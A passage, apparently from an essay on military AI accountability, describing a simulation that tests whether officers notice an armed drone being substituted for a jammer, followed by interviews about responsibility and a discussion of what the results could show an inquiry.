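| Know each part's limits | At 09:13 State X's drone loses one of its sensors | Whether B asks for a second source before relying on its location |
| Accept or refuse a handover | In some versions the transfer record does not show who receives the software's alerts | Whether B demands the missing entry or refuses |
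| Notice that an approval no longer fits | At 09:14 an armed drone replaces the jammer | Wrong strikes stopped, justified ones blocked, and time left when B acts |

The simulation continues after the strike so that staff can see whether anyone asks what else depends on the substation and passes on a warning before the clinic's backup power runs out at 09:40.

Before the officers learn how they did, staff interview them with questions that Devitt developed for this purpose. They ask when the officers felt responsible, when they felt free to apply their own judgement, and when they felt capable of making the decision. If an officer felt fully responsible at 09:14 but incapable of doing anything, the interview has identified a moral crumple zone before anyone has died as a result.

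Officers who have seen one bad substitution will watch for the next, so their behavior in the first version they complete is the best guide to how they would act unprepared. Groups of 20 are also too small to show any but large differences, and a simulated family does not create the same stress as a real one.

The results would still help an inquiry. Suppose that 18 of the 20 strangers miss the substitution when no alert arrives, but 17 of them stop the drone when one does. A real commander who missed it without an alert would have done what nearly anyone in that position would do. A commander who dismissed a clear alert would have a much weaker excuse, as would a force that had seen these results and deployed the software in combat without alerts.
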